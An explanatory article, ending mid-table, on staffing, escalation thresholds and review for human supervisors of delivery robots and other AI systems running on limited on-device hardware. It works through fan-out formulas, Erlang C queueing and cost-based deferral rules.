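# Human supervision of AI systems with limited local computing power: staffing, escalation and review

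## Background: machines that decide on their own hardware

Local compute is the processing power, memory and energy available on the device itself rather than in a remote data centre. Delivery robots, drones, handheld scanners in clinics and some software agents (programs that carry out tasks on a phone or computer with little prompting) choose their next action with a model small enough to run on the device. Most can connect to more powerful remote computers, but the connection may be slow, and it may drop in a tunnel or basement. Because the onboard model makes mistakes, operators employ supervisors, who help, correct or stop one or more of the machines. There are far fewer supervisors than machines, so someone has to decide how to divide the supervisors' attention.

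Engineers call this setting "the edge". *Multilinguality at the Edge* (2026), a survey of language models for places with little computing infrastructure, explains that memory limits which models a device can load and processing power limits how fast they run. Energy is a further limit on battery-powered devices.

### How small the machines are

The chip maker NVIDIA sells a family of boards for robots and drones. According to its *Jetson Orin* specifications, the 8 GB Orin Nano performs up to 67 trillion operations per second and draws between 7 and 25 watts. Running at 25 watts for a twelve-hour day, it would use 300 watt-hours from the battery that also drives the robot's wheels.

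Memory is often a tighter limit than speed. A language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) is small by current standards, yet one such model, Mistral-7B, needs 13 GB uncompressed, according to *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026). Developers therefore store each parameter in fewer bits. At 4 bits each, 7 billion parameters take about 3.5 GB, which fits on the board and leaves some room for everything else. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) describes a talking assistant on an Orin Nano. Only small, compressed models fitted, speech recognition and speech output added to the memory shortage, and the software began to run out of memory when its input passed about 10,000 tokens (word fragments).

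Phones have similar limits. Apple puts a 3-billion-parameter model on its devices and, on the most capable ones, a 20-billion-parameter model. The larger model does not fit in working memory, so the device keeps it in flash storage and loads only 1 to 4 billion parameters for a given request. Flash is too slow to load different parameters for every token, so the software selects them when a prompt arrives and updates the selection only periodically. Apps can also rarely use all of a phone's resources. *Mobile AI Factory* (2026), which fits specialised language models to particular phones, limits a spam checker in a messaging app to 512 MB of memory and about 10 joules of energy.

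Portable medical devices vary too much in memory and power for one figure to cover them all. A phone-sized device might have as much of both as a phone. A smaller one might be closer to Google's Coral board. *Characterizing the Performance of Accelerated Jetson Edge Devices* (2025) reports that this board has 8 MB of memory on its AI chip and 1 to 4 GB off the chip, and works within 2 watts. Connected sensors, the bottom tier in *Closing the Semantic-Edge Gap* (2026), have milliwatts of power and less than a megabyte of memory.

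How much computing power counts as "limited" varies. The largest Orin boards have 64 GB of memory, and some roboticists count a desktop graphics card as an edge device. The limit also changes as hardware improves. NVIDIA's *Robotics and Edge AI* says the newest robots from Serve Robotics, a delivery company, have five times the computing power of the previous generation. A staffing plan that fits this year's robot may therefore not fit its replacement.

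### What the limit does to the supervisor's job

A smaller model generally makes more errors than a larger one trained in the same way. Apple accordingly reserves complex reasoning and multi-step tool use for its most capable server model, though this design choice doesn't show how much the error rates differ. The difference depends heavily on the task. A small model trained only to find kerbs may find them as well as a large general model does.

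Pavement robots show how hard it is to isolate the effect of better computers. MIT Technology Review's *Why sidewalk delivery robots still need safety drivers too* (2018) reported that in January 2018 Starship Technologies' robots could cross a road independently only half the time, and that the company employed 100 remote operators. It blamed both cheap computers and cheap sensors. Starship's *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) claims more than 125,000 crossings a day "without active human supervision". The two figures measure different things, and the second comes from the company itself. Even at face value, they don't show how much of the improvement came from better computers and how much from better training data.

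More errors make a second check more valuable, but the device has little capacity for one. In a data centre, a developer can have another model examine the first one's decision. On the 8 GB board, two compressed 7-billion-parameter models would fill 7 GB and leave 1 GB for the operating system, the camera software and the input. Running one model several times and comparing the answers saves memory but takes more time and battery power. So the check tends to move off the device, to a larger model or to a person.

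A remote supervisor sees only what the link can carry. Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K*, the company's annual report to American regulators, describes a fleet of over 2,000 pavement robots, which remote supervisors watch through video streamed over mobile networks. The robots can reach 18 kilometres per hour, or 5 metres per second. If the video arrives half a second late and the supervisor's command takes another half second to return, a robot at top speed has moved 5 metres, not counting the time the supervisor spends thinking. A narrow link may also force the supervisor to choose between a sharper picture and a shorter delay. A machine with ample computing power would have the same problems with the link, but would need it less often.

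When the link fails, the machine can only take its fallback action, which is something it can do safely without help, such as stopping, hovering or pulling over. The fallback has to work when everything else has failed, which is a strong reason to keep it simple. Serve's robots have a mechanical brake that brings them to a complete stop if power, electronics or computing fails. They also brake automatically when a supervisor's command would lead to a collision, so in this one case the on-board system overrides the human. Serve has told investors that robots relying mainly on human oversight cannot reach the highest levels of safety, because people make errors too. The design follows from this view, since people help the robots finish their trips but the robots avoid collisions without waiting for human input.

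Even simple fallbacks have drawbacks. A robot that stops is a nuisance on a wide pavement and a hazard halfway over a crossing. A hovering drone drains its battery. A medical device can withhold its result and refer the patient for an ordinary test, but this takes more of the patient's time.

### What an unsure machine can do

Suppose a robot reaches a junction and its model gives a low confidence score to "the road is clear". The robot can cross anyway and risk an error, or take the fallback action and wait at the kerb. It can also escalate the decision, which means handing it to a larger model or to a person.

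Asking the larger model usually costs less than asking a person, and the model does not get tired. However, it needs the link, and it works from the same camera picture as the small model. If developers trained the small model on the large one's outputs, the two may also make the same mistakes. A person may know things that neither model does, such as what a strip of police tape across a pavement means, but answers more slowly and may be busy with another robot. A designer can combine the options by having the robot ask the larger model first, then a person if doubt remains, and stay at the kerb until an answer comes.

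The escalation threshold is the confidence level below which the machine refers a decision to a supervisor instead of acting. Raising it catches more errors but also sends supervisors more cases, many of them unnecessarily. Errors the machine makes with high confidence still go uncaught, because it doesn't escalate them. The threshold's usefulness therefore depends on the machine's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

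### Advice and control from a distance

A remote person can help a machine in two ways, which the word "teleoperation" does not clearly distinguish. The standard terms come from J3016, published by the engineering society SAE International. In remote driving, a person at a distance controls the machine's movement directly. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in a European glossary, gives SAE's definition, which covers real-time braking, steering, acceleration and gear changes. It also explains that SAE avoids "teleoperation" because authors use it inconsistently. In remote assistance, the person supplies information or advice when an event requires it, and the machine controls its movement throughout. BSI (2023), the British standards body, adds that the advice may include a revised goal or task.

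SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) illustrates the difference between remote driving and remote assistance with a vehicle that needs to pass something. It is remote driving if a remote person steers the vehicle past, and remote assistance if the person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the pass on its own.

The difference between remote driving and remote assistance is large for a machine with a weak link. If the link drops during remote driving, the machine keeps moving with nobody in control until its fallback takes over, whereas during remote assistance it waits for advice. Remote driving also occupies one person fully for as long as it lasts, while assistance may take only a few seconds before the supervisor can turn to another machine. However, assistance needs a more capable on-board model, because the model must turn an instruction such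 as "go round on the left" into safe movement.

The distinction now has legal weight in California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines the remote assistant and the remote driver as separate roles. The department aligned both definitions with J3016 after companies objected to its earlier draft, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). The rules also formally define the fallback as a "minimal risk condition", which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

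### Four forms of supervision

Remote assistance and remote driving describe what a supervisor does on stepping in. How the supervisor comes to step in is a separate matter.

| Form | What the supervisor does | What it needs | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Accepts or rejects an action before the machine takes it | A free person and a working link every time | The machine waits, and a person who has approved hundreds of sound actions may stop examining them |
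| Watching continuously | Follows video or status displays and steps in on seeing trouble | Steady attention and a steady picture | Attention may drift when little happens |
| Answering requests | Responds when the machine asks | A machine that can detect its own difficulty | Confident errors pass unseen |
| Reviewing afterwards | Examines records of finished actions | Stored records and time | It comes too late for the case under review |

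In practice, operators mix these. Serve's supervisors monitor the fleet and also assist in predefined situations such as crossings. Because the robots can drive in some places without anyone overseeing their movement, one supervisor can oversee several deliveries at once, though the company's description includes no ratio.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that human approval of each action is not the safest way to supervise military targeting, though many people consider it safest when the stakes are high. He argues that a person under extreme time pressure, with no more information than the system has, cannot reliably correct its individual decisions. He recommends that people instead set the balance between kinds of error before deployment, then monitor the system for signs that it is failing as a whole. The essay contains no measurements,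 and its argument depends mainly on the claim that the supervisor has no more information than the system. That claim is often false for machines with small models. For example, a supervisor may see at once that a crowd is waiting for a parade and will not clear soon, while the robot detects only obstacles. The claim is more accurate when the supervisor has three seconds to look at a blurred picture.

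### The decisions, and a fleet to try them on

Anyone who runs such machines must make four design decisions. Staffing is the number of supervisors to employ, which depends on fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise without loss of performance. Escalation covers when a machine requests help and what it does while it waits. Answering covers who or what responds, and whether they give advice or take direct control. Review covers who checks the answers and how many answers are checked. DGITM's *Remote intervention* (2024), from the French transport ministry, explains that a French decree already separates answering from review. One person carries out remote interventions, and another is responsible for verifying that the procedures are followed.

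Decisions about staffing, escalation and review affect one another. A more cautious escalation threshold produces more requests, which require more staff. A second checker, who reviews decisions that a person or machine has already examined, takes time that could have been spent answering requests.

An imaginary fleet of 100 pavement delivery robots, modelled loosely on Serve's, works from one depot in one city. Each robot drives itself and carries cameras, distance sensors and a board like the 8 GB Orin Nano. When a robot cannot interpret a crossing or its way is blocked, it can send video over the mobile network to a supervisor, who normally gives remote assistance. Its fallback action is to stop. If a robot breaks down or runs out of charge, someone has to fetch it.

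On a quiet day, robots' requests for help arrive one at a time. In a surge, many machines request help at once because of a shared cause. For example, a storm that floods the kerbs or a power cut that darkens the traffic signals can lead thirty robots to request help within a few minutes. The same storm may also slow the network that carries their video. The operator has to decide how many supervisors to schedule before knowing whether there will be a surge, and whether anyone should check the previous day's answers during quiet periods.

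### What kind of evidence there is

Few studies vary local compute while holding the rest of the system constant. Most of what researchers know about supervision comes from simulated control rooms, hospital software with ample computing power, road vehicles that carry far more hardware than a pavement robot, and software agents that run on remote servers. Findings about human attention should transfer fairly well to systems with limited local compute, because a person watching a screen has the same limits whatever the hardware, but error rates and hourly request counts should transfer badly because they depend on the particular model and the hardware it runs on.

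The evidence comes in five kinds. Researchers can use theory to work out what follows from stated assumptions, such as how waiting times grow as requests increase, but not to check whether those assumptions hold in a real city. Laboratory experiments can show cause because the researcher changes one thing and assigns people to conditions at random. However, their sessions are usually short, and nobody gets hurt. Field trials measure effects on real work with real consequences, but each is limited to one workplace and one version of the software. Records of deployed systems show what operators actually do and at what scale, though companies choose much of what they publish and seldom offer a comparison group. Failure reports can trace an accident minute by minute and expose a weakness that no one had thought to test. They cannot show how often such failures happen, because nobody files a report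 when the same arrangement works.

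## How many supervisors a fleet needs

A first estimate of staffing needs only two measurements, which Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) define in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. Neglect time is the expected time a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is the expected time a person must then spend with the robot to bring it back to its best performance.

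### Fan-out from two measurements

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the share of a supervisor's time that one robot takes up. With NT for neglect time and IT for interaction time, that share is

IT ÷ (IT + NT)

If one robot takes a tenth of a person's time, the person can look after ten of them. Fan-out is therefore the share turned upside down:

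fan-out = (IT + NT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1

Crandall and colleagues get the same result by counting. If three interaction times fit into one neglect time, a supervisor who has just finished with one robot can help three others before the first needs attention again, so one supervisor can handle four robots.

Suppose that each of the 100 delivery robots in the imaginary fleet asks for help once every 50 minutes, and that each request takes a supervisor 1.5 minutes. Fan-out is then 50 ÷ 1.5 + 1, or about 34 robots per supervisor, so three people could in principle look after all 100. Both times are invented, and a real operator would have to measure them.

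Limited local compute can affect both how often robots ask for help and how long each request takes. A robot with a weaker on-board model will probably ask more often, and at 2.4 requests an hour, fan-out (the number of robots one person can supervise) falls to about 18. A slow link makes each request take longer, and doubling the time per request from 90 to 180 seconds also reduces fan-out to about 18.

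Neglect time shortens when the robot's surroundings are cluttered or when the manager insists on a higher standard of performance. A designer can lengthen it without improving anything by slowing the robot down. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach its next obstacle, so a person can ignore it for longer, but it also arrives later. They also found neglect time hard to measure, because people often step in before the robot gets into difficulty, for instance when they see it heading into a dead end. People who distrust a robot step in even sooner. One remedy is to give a person more robots than they can handle and count how many are working effectively at any moment. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood calculate this number from the robots' activity time instead of their neglect time.

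Few fleets consist of identical robots, especially when each new generation carries a faster computer. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues replace the single ratio with a test of whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the supervisor to deal with all the others. Suppose an old robot needs attention every four minutes and shares a supervisor with three newer ones that take 90 seconds each to deal with. The newer robots could together occupy the supervisor for four and a half minutes, so the team fails the test, no matter how rarely they need attention.

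### What waiting does to the figure

The formula describes an ideal in which requests never overlap and the supervisor notices each one at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a machine spends waiting, WT:

fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

A drone counts as waiting only when it needs the operator and the operator is either busy with another drone or hasn't noticed. The time the operator spends thinking about the problem isn't counted as waiting because it is already part of interaction time (IT).

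In one experiment on supervision delays, 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. The operators took 81.5 seconds on average to deal with a drone once they had selected it. Drones that had to queue waited 35 seconds on average. When an operator failed to notice a problem, the delay averaged 264 seconds.

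Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on the operators' planning software. The cut was smallest with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. It was largest with a version that forecast busy periods and recommended schedule changes. Operators using this version became so absorbed in adjusting the future schedule that they missed drones that needed help at the time.

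Only three people used each version, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying their numbers to other settings. Their operators also often had to discover problems unaided, while the delivery robots signal when they are stuck. A clear alarm should remove much of the 264-second delay when a robot detects that it needs help, but not when it makes an error without detecting it. The laboratory experiments on attention, discussed later, address that second case. If the same percentage cuts did apply to the delivery fleet, fan-out would fall from 34 to between 11 and 22, and the fleet would need five to nine people instead of three.

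The revised formula also has a practical weakness. An operator must know the waiting time to use it, but the waiting time depends on the number of supervisors, which the operator is trying to work out.

### Predicting the queue

Queueing theory supplies the missing step. Its usual tool for this purpose is the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish telephone engineer A. K. Erlang and long familiar to managers of call centres. It takes three inputs:

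- a, the load, which is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes
- c, the number of supervisors
- s, the average time needed to handle a request

The fleet makes 120 requests an hour and each takes a fortieth of an hour, so the load is 3. In other words, the requests contain enough work to occupy three people without a break. The formula first gives the chance that a new request finds every supervisor busy. It is easiest to read with one part set aside as X (c! means c × (c − 1) × … × 1):

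X = (aᶜ ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a)

chance of waiting = X ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + X)

The mean wait, averaged over all requests including those answered at once, is then

mean wait = chance of waiting × s ÷ (c − a)

With five supervisors, X is (243 ÷ 120) × 5 ÷ 2, or 5.06. The other terms in the second formula add up to 16.38, so the chance of waiting is 5.06 ÷ 21.44, or 24%. The mean wait is 0.24 × 90 ÷ 2, or about 11 seconds.

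| Supervisors | Share of time busy | Requests that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 51% | 46 seconds |
| 5 | 60% | 24% | 11 seconds |
| 6 | 50% | 10% | 3 seconds |

The spare capacity, c − a, explains why the fourth and fifth supervisors make so much difference. Three supervisors have no spare capacity. They can't make up the time they lose when requests are few, so the backlog that builds when requests bunch together never clears, and the formula gives an infinite wait. Four supervisors are each idle for a quarter of the shift, but cutting one would remove the spare capacity that keeps the wait to 46 seconds.

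Whether 46 seconds is acceptable depends mostly on where the robot has stopped. Workload is another reason to prefer five supervisors to four. Four supervisors would be busy 75% of the time, and Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time.

Keeping five people on duty also takes more than five employees. If the depot runs twelve hours a day, seven days a week, the five posts require 420 hours of work a week. At 40 hours each, that is eleven employees, not counting cover for holidays and illness.

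### One shared queue or five separate ones

The 11-second wait depends on a shared queue, in which any free supervisor takes the next request. If each of the five supervisors instead had 20 robots of their own, they would be as busy as before, with a load of 0.6 each, but the mean wait would rise to 135 seconds.

The supervisors and robots are the same, so the extra two minutes come entirely from times when one supervisor has three robots waiting and another has none. In a shared queue, the idle supervisor would take one of the three.

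The best argument for separate groups is familiarity. Someone who handles the same 20 robots every day may learn which crossings cause problems for them, and may need less time to work out what a camera is showing. Cummings and Mitchell say that operators lose time reorienting themselves when they switch between machines, though their experiment could not separate this from the rest of the interaction time. Familiarity would have to cut handling time by about a third, from 90 seconds to about 60, for robots to spend no more total time stopped than they do with the shared queue. A compromise is to send each request to the person who knows the area if that person is free, and otherwise to anyone who is.

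### A surge

Suppose a storm makes every moving robot request help six times an hour, five times the usual rate. If all 100 robots kept moving, the load would be 15. Six supervisors keep the average wait to three seconds on a normal day, but this load is far more than they can handle. Erlang C can't give a wait time here because the load exceeds the number of supervisors.

The queue eventually stops growing, though, because stopped robots make no new requests. Six people can answer 240 requests an hour, which is what 40 moving robots produce at six requests an hour each. So the fleet settles with about 40 robots moving and 60 stopped, of which 6 are getting help and 54 are waiting. The average wait is then about 13.5 minutes.

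The number of stopped robots rises quickly, to about 39 after ten minutes and 57 after half an hour. Once the storm ends and requests return to normal, the six supervisors need roughly another 20 minutes to clear the backlog. Someone on call who takes half an hour to reach the depot will therefore miss most of a short surge. People already in the building, such as those checking the previous day's answers, are more useful as a reserve if they have the training and a spare screen.

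This estimate is probably optimistic because it keeps the handling time at 90 seconds. If bad weather also degrades the video, so that each request takes three minutes, the number of moving robots halves again to 20. Hiring for the peak would be expensive. About 13 supervisors would have to be busy at all times, with more on hand to keep the queue short. Even then, only 87 robots would be moving at once, because each would spend 90 seconds with a supervisor after every ten minutes of driving.

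Reducing the number of requests may be cheaper. For example, the operator can keep robots at the depot when a storm is forecast. One answer may also resolve several requests that have the same cause. If ten robots have stopped because the same traffic signal is out, a supervisor who finds a safe way round might be able to send it to all ten. If each answer released two robots on average, six people could keep nearly 80 moving. A blackout in San Francisco, covered later in the case reports, caused a surge of such requests from driverless taxis.

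### Where the formula breaks down

Erlang C holds exactly only under conditions that no control room fully meets.

Requests must arrive at random and independently of one another. Surges break this condition, and so do smaller peaks on ordinary days, such as when schools close and several crossings fill at once. A daily average hides these peaks, so an operator should calculate staffing for the busiest quarter of an hour as well as for the whole day.

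The formula assumes that all supervisors work equally fast. If one member of a team of four takes twice as long as the others, the team has the capacity of 3.5 people, which halves its spare capacity when the load is 3. The formula also ignores whether answers are right. If one answer in five leaves the robot stuck and it has to request help again, the load rises from 3 to 3.75 and four supervisors are busy 94% of the time.

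The calculation also assumes that supervisors don't tire. Suppose that by the end of a shift they need 120 seconds for a request that used to take 90. The load rises from 3 to 4, and the mean wait with five supervisors rises from 11 seconds to about 66, a sixfold increase from handling times that are only a third longer. Perhaps the most useful lesson of the calculation is that a small error in measuring handling time can make a staffing plan fail.

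The formula also requires handling times to follow an exponential distribution, in which most requests are short and a few are long. If a handful of requests take very long, such as when a robot needs twenty minutes of remote driving, waits will be longer than the formula predicts.

The formula also errs on the safe side by overestimating waits. It assumes an endless supply of requests, but a fleet has a fixed number of robots, and those already stopped make no new requests. Correcting for this cuts the wait from 11 seconds to 8 when five supervisors share a queue, and from 135 seconds to about 95 when the robots are split into separate groups of 20, so sharing the queue is still better. With three supervisors, the queue no longer grows without limit, but waits average about three minutes.

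### Requests that cannot wait

A robot at a kerb can wait, but a car joining a motorway can't. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, studied remote supervisors who take control of a self-driving car whenever it could collide with another vehicle as it merges. If every supervisor is busy, the car merges unsupervised. There is no queue, so what matters is the share of requests that nobody answers:

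missed share = (aᶜ ÷ c!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ/c!)

By this formula, with a load of 3, five supervisors would miss 11% of requests and six would miss 5%. Missing fewer than one in a thousand would take ten supervisors. Machines that can safely stop and wait could therefore make do with about half as many people.

Hickert and colleagues also made a rough estimate of how many cars one person could cover if a supervisor oversaw every merge in the United States. They took an average motorway trip of 15 miles at 50 miles an hour, which lasts 18 minutes, with one merge per trip and 60 seconds of a supervisor's time per merge. Each car then needs a supervisor for one eighteenth of its trip, so one person could cover 18 cars. Motorways and similar roads carry only about a third of the distance that Americans drive, which raises the figure to 52 cars of all kinds. (One sentence in the paper has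 66, but the derivation leads to 52.)

The estimate holds only if merges arrive one after another "without gaps or delays". Eighteen cars that each need a supervisor for an eighteenth of the time make a load of 1. If the merges come at random, the paper's formula shows that a single supervisor would miss half of them. The range from 18 to 52 is best treated as an upper limit that only a large shared pool could approach. It also covers only one manoeuvre, and a person who had to deal with roadworks and breakdowns as well could look after fewer cars. The staffing records discussed later are a better guide to what companies do.

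The paper's more durable result is that cooperation between self-driving cars can reduce the number of merges that need a person. In some of its calculations, self-driving cars already on the motorway shared their planned paths and slowed down to let others in. With 30% of vehicles self-driving, the same team of supervisors covered 99.9999% of requests when the cars cooperated and just over 90% when they did not. These are theoretical results for idealised traffic on a circular road. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024), a follow-up from MIT, uses real traffic data and again supports human supervision as a way to deploy imperfect vehicles in some dangerous places. It also adds a second way for the same number of supervisors to cover more vehicles, by pooling their work across larger regions. Pooling across cities has the same advantage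 as the shared queue, and it should also reduce surges in requests, since a storm in one city does not affect the robots in another.

### Choosing which robot gets the next free person

When several robots are waiting, someone has to decide which to help first. If all requests take about equally long, the order doesn't affect the average wait, because helping one robot sooner means helping another later. The order matters when some robots' delays do more harm than others'. In the delivery fleet, a robot stopped on a crossing should go ahead of one stopped at a kerb.

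Roboticists have also tried to automate subtler choices. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2022. Robots' control software has changed a great deal since then, so the sizes of the gains are now mostly of historical interest, but the rules still apply.

Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, judged rules by what they called return on human effort. Put simply, this is

(supervisors ÷ robots) × total reward ÷ (1 + total human time)

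where the reward counts the tasks that the whole fleet completes. A rule scores well if the robots achieve a lot for each minute of help. The robots also learned from the help they received and shared what they learned, so a supervisor's minute could pay off later across the fleet.

Their preferred rule first helps robots that are stuck, then those that are unsure what to do, and then those that seem likely to get stuck. At the very start of training it ignores stuck robots, on the reasoning that all the robots still perform so poorly that teaching is a better use of time than rescue. In tests on 100 simulated robots learning to walk or to turn a cube in a mechanical hand, the rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the rules it was compared with, and completed more tasks in all three simulated settings.

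The ten supervisors in those simulations were computer programs that always knew what was going on and switched between robots instantly. In a physical test, where two people helped four robot arms push blocks around a table, the rule did only slightly better than the alternatives. One likely reason is that people often have several equally good moves to choose from. A robot that has learned from them is unsure which move to make, even though any would do, and takes up a supervisor's time unnecessarily. With the simulated hand, the task was too hard for the robots to do alone, so rescuing stuck robots promptly gave them more opportunities to get stuck again. A delivery company might do better to send a robot home after its third failure at the same junction than to keep putting it at the front of the queue.

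A different approach is to learn from the supervisor which robot to help first. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) had people manage four robots in a video game, few enough to watch all at once, and recorded which robot they chose to control at each moment. A program learned from these choices to score how much each robot needed the person. It then scored twelve robots and automatically switched the person to the one with the highest score.

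The person may have passed over a robot in trouble because another was in worse trouble, so the program learned only that the chosen robot needed help more than the others did. In tests with a simulated user whose true preferences were known, the program's top choice matched the user's 79% of the time, compared with 32% for a simpler method that treated every robot passed over as needing no help.

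Twelve participants then managed twelve robots with and without the program, and their robots did significantly better with it. However, retraining the robots on the help they had received brought no significant improvement, and participants felt significantly more successful with the program only until they saw their scores. In a pilot, a version that only highlighted the suggested robot confused people, who preferred automatic switching. Because the program learns from the supervisor's choices, a supervisor who habitually neglects robots at a certain kind of junction will teach it to neglect them too, across a larger fleet.

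Both methods assume that a supervisor can reach any robot equally quickly, which is roughly true over a network but not when the supervisor has to walk. Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell (2022), in *Traversing Supervisor Problem*, considered small farm robots that get stuck between rows of crops, where someone may need to move a fallen plant by hand. They note that cheap robots on long-range outdoor links often can't send enough video for remote control, so this case is especially relevant to machines with little computing power and a poor connection.

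A supervisor who rescues robots on foot ends each rescue in a different place, which changes how long the next one takes. The nearest robot may lie in the opposite direction from three others that stand close together. Comparing every possible order soon becomes impractical, because ten stranded robots can be visited in more than 3.6 million orders. Ji and colleagues value each visit by the extra distance the robot could then travel, minus a penalty for the supervisor's walking time, so some robots may not be worth visiting. Their method finds a good route on the assumption that every robot will stay where it is, sends the supervisor on the first leg, and then recalculates from the new positions. On a simulated farm, it finished the work sooner and with less human working time than the simpler methods they tried. In the delivery fleet, the same calculation applies to the van that collects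 robots with flat batteries, which needs its own staff in addition to the people at the screens.

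## When a machine should ask for help

Asking for help takes up a supervisor's time and delays the machine, but acting alone risks an error. The escalation threshold should be set at the confidence level where the expected harm from an error equals the harm from the interruption and delay.

### Working out the threshold from costs

The standard rule comes from C. K. Chow, who published it in 1957 and 1970. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the general form, in which a program should decline to answer when the probability that its best answer is correct is at most 1 − c, where c is the penalty for declining divided by the penalty for an error.

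Suppose a delivery robot is about to cross a road that it judges to be clear. An error costs 100 units on average. A supervisor's check costs 2 units, counting both the supervisor's time and the delay, and supervisors get 2% of cases wrong. If p is the robot's chance of being right, then

cost of acting = 100 × (1 − p)

cost of asking = 2 + 0.02 × 100 = 4

Acting costs more than 4 whenever p is below 96%, so the robot should ask below that level. The same sum can be written as

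threshold = person's accuracy − (cost of a check ÷ cost of an error)

which here is 98% − 2%. If an error costs only 10 units, the threshold falls to 78%. If it costs 1,000, the threshold rises to 97.8%. It can never exceed 98%, because above that level the robot is more reliable than the person it would be asking.

*Removable Defects* (2026) concludes from Chow's rule that the threshold is "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", and that a system is badly built if nobody can adjust the threshold when the stakes change. A delivery robot might therefore use one threshold for a driveway and a higher one for a four-lane road. A robot that mistakes a clear road for a blocked one loses only some time, so the 96% threshold should apply to decisions to cross but not to decisions to wait.

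*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold a case falls on, not its exact probability. If the threshold lies between 90% and 97%, a robot that mistakes 97% for 99.9% will still act correctly, but one that mistakes it for 90% won't.

### When supervisors are scarce

The 96% threshold works only if a supervisor is free to answer. Suppose the fleet makes 1,000 crossing decisions an hour and 200 of them fall below 96%. At 90 seconds each, 200 requests would occupy all five supervisors for the full hour. If the operator limits requests to 120 an hour, which five people can answer after a short wait, the robots should send the 120 cases with the lowest confidence. This lowers the threshold to the level that produces 120 requests, perhaps 90%.

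At 90% confidence, the fleet loses 10 units by acting and 4 by asking, so it loses up to 6 extra units on each case it no longer sends to a supervisor. A sixth supervisor working at the same pace could take another 24 requests an hour, which would save at most 144 units an hour.

The limit on each person's workload has to apply over a short enough period. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets a maximum number of cases for each expert in each batch, such as a day's work, because balancing the workload over a month can still overload people on particular days. For robots that need an answer within seconds, the period would have to be minutes.

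A more flexible approach is to let the threshold move with the queue. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive the best rule for a language model that can either answer a query or pass it to human experts:

threshold = 1 − M(b) ÷ cost of an error

Here b is the number of cases already waiting, and M(b) is the total penalty for adding one more, including the delay to later cases. M(b) rises as the queue grows, so the threshold falls. In the main simulations, a query arrived every round and the experts had a 35% chance of finishing one, so they could check only about a third of the queries. When experts were slow, the method that accounted for the queue generally did far better than methods that ignored it.

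Lowering the confidence threshold when the queue is long could be dangerous on a street. A storm makes robots less reliable and lengthens the queue at the same time, so the threshold would fall just as errors became more likely. Saketos and colleagues' system can only answer or ask, but a robot can also stop. When the queue is long, a robot at a kerb should stay there rather than cross at 85% confidence.

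### When stated confidence is wrong

Chow's rule gives the best decisions only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. Suppose a robot reports 97% confidence in a group of decisions but is right in only 90% of them. It acts because 97% is above the threshold. Over 100 such decisions it makes 10 errors, which cost 1,000 units. Asking for help each time would have cost 200 units for the checks and another 200 for the supervisors' two errors, or 400 in total.

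The usual measure of this problem is expected calibration error. *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs* (2024) describes the calculation, which sorts a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. The average can be low even when one bin has a serious fault. If only a tenth of the robot's decisions fall in the 97% bin and its other estimates are perfect, the calibration error is 0.7 percentage points. The operator should therefore check the bins near the threshold as well as the average.

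Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct when the scores rank decisions in the right order. The operator can compare past scores with outcomes and fit a curve that converts a stated 97% into 90%. Platt scaling, a common version, needs very little computing power. Fitting a curve doesn't help if the scores don't separate good decisions from bad ones.

Saketos and colleagues had small language models answer each question 20 times and used the level of agreement as the model's confidence. Agreement was a useful guide to accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems but nearly useless on medical exam questions. Even when all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, a model with 4 billion parameters was right only 79% of the time, and one with 0.6 billion only 68%. On these questions, a rule that relied on the level of agreement without correcting it had 20 to 65 times as much extra loss, compared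 with an ideal rule, as the best method that learned from the experts' answers.

A machine that learns from supervisors' answers gets feedback only on the cases it sends them. If it overestimates its accuracy on some kind of case, it stops sending those cases and gets no answers that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until enough answers have come back. Their system assumes that experts are always right. In the delivery fleet, supervisors could also check a random sample of crossings that the robots made without asking.

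### Asking where the person does better

A threshold on confidence takes no account of what the supervisor is good at. Suppose supervisors can take only one of these two kinds of case:

| Situation | Robot is right | Person is right | Cost of acting | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare on the camera | 80% | 82% | 20 | 2 + 18 = 20 |
| Police tape across the pavement | 90% | 99% | 10 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

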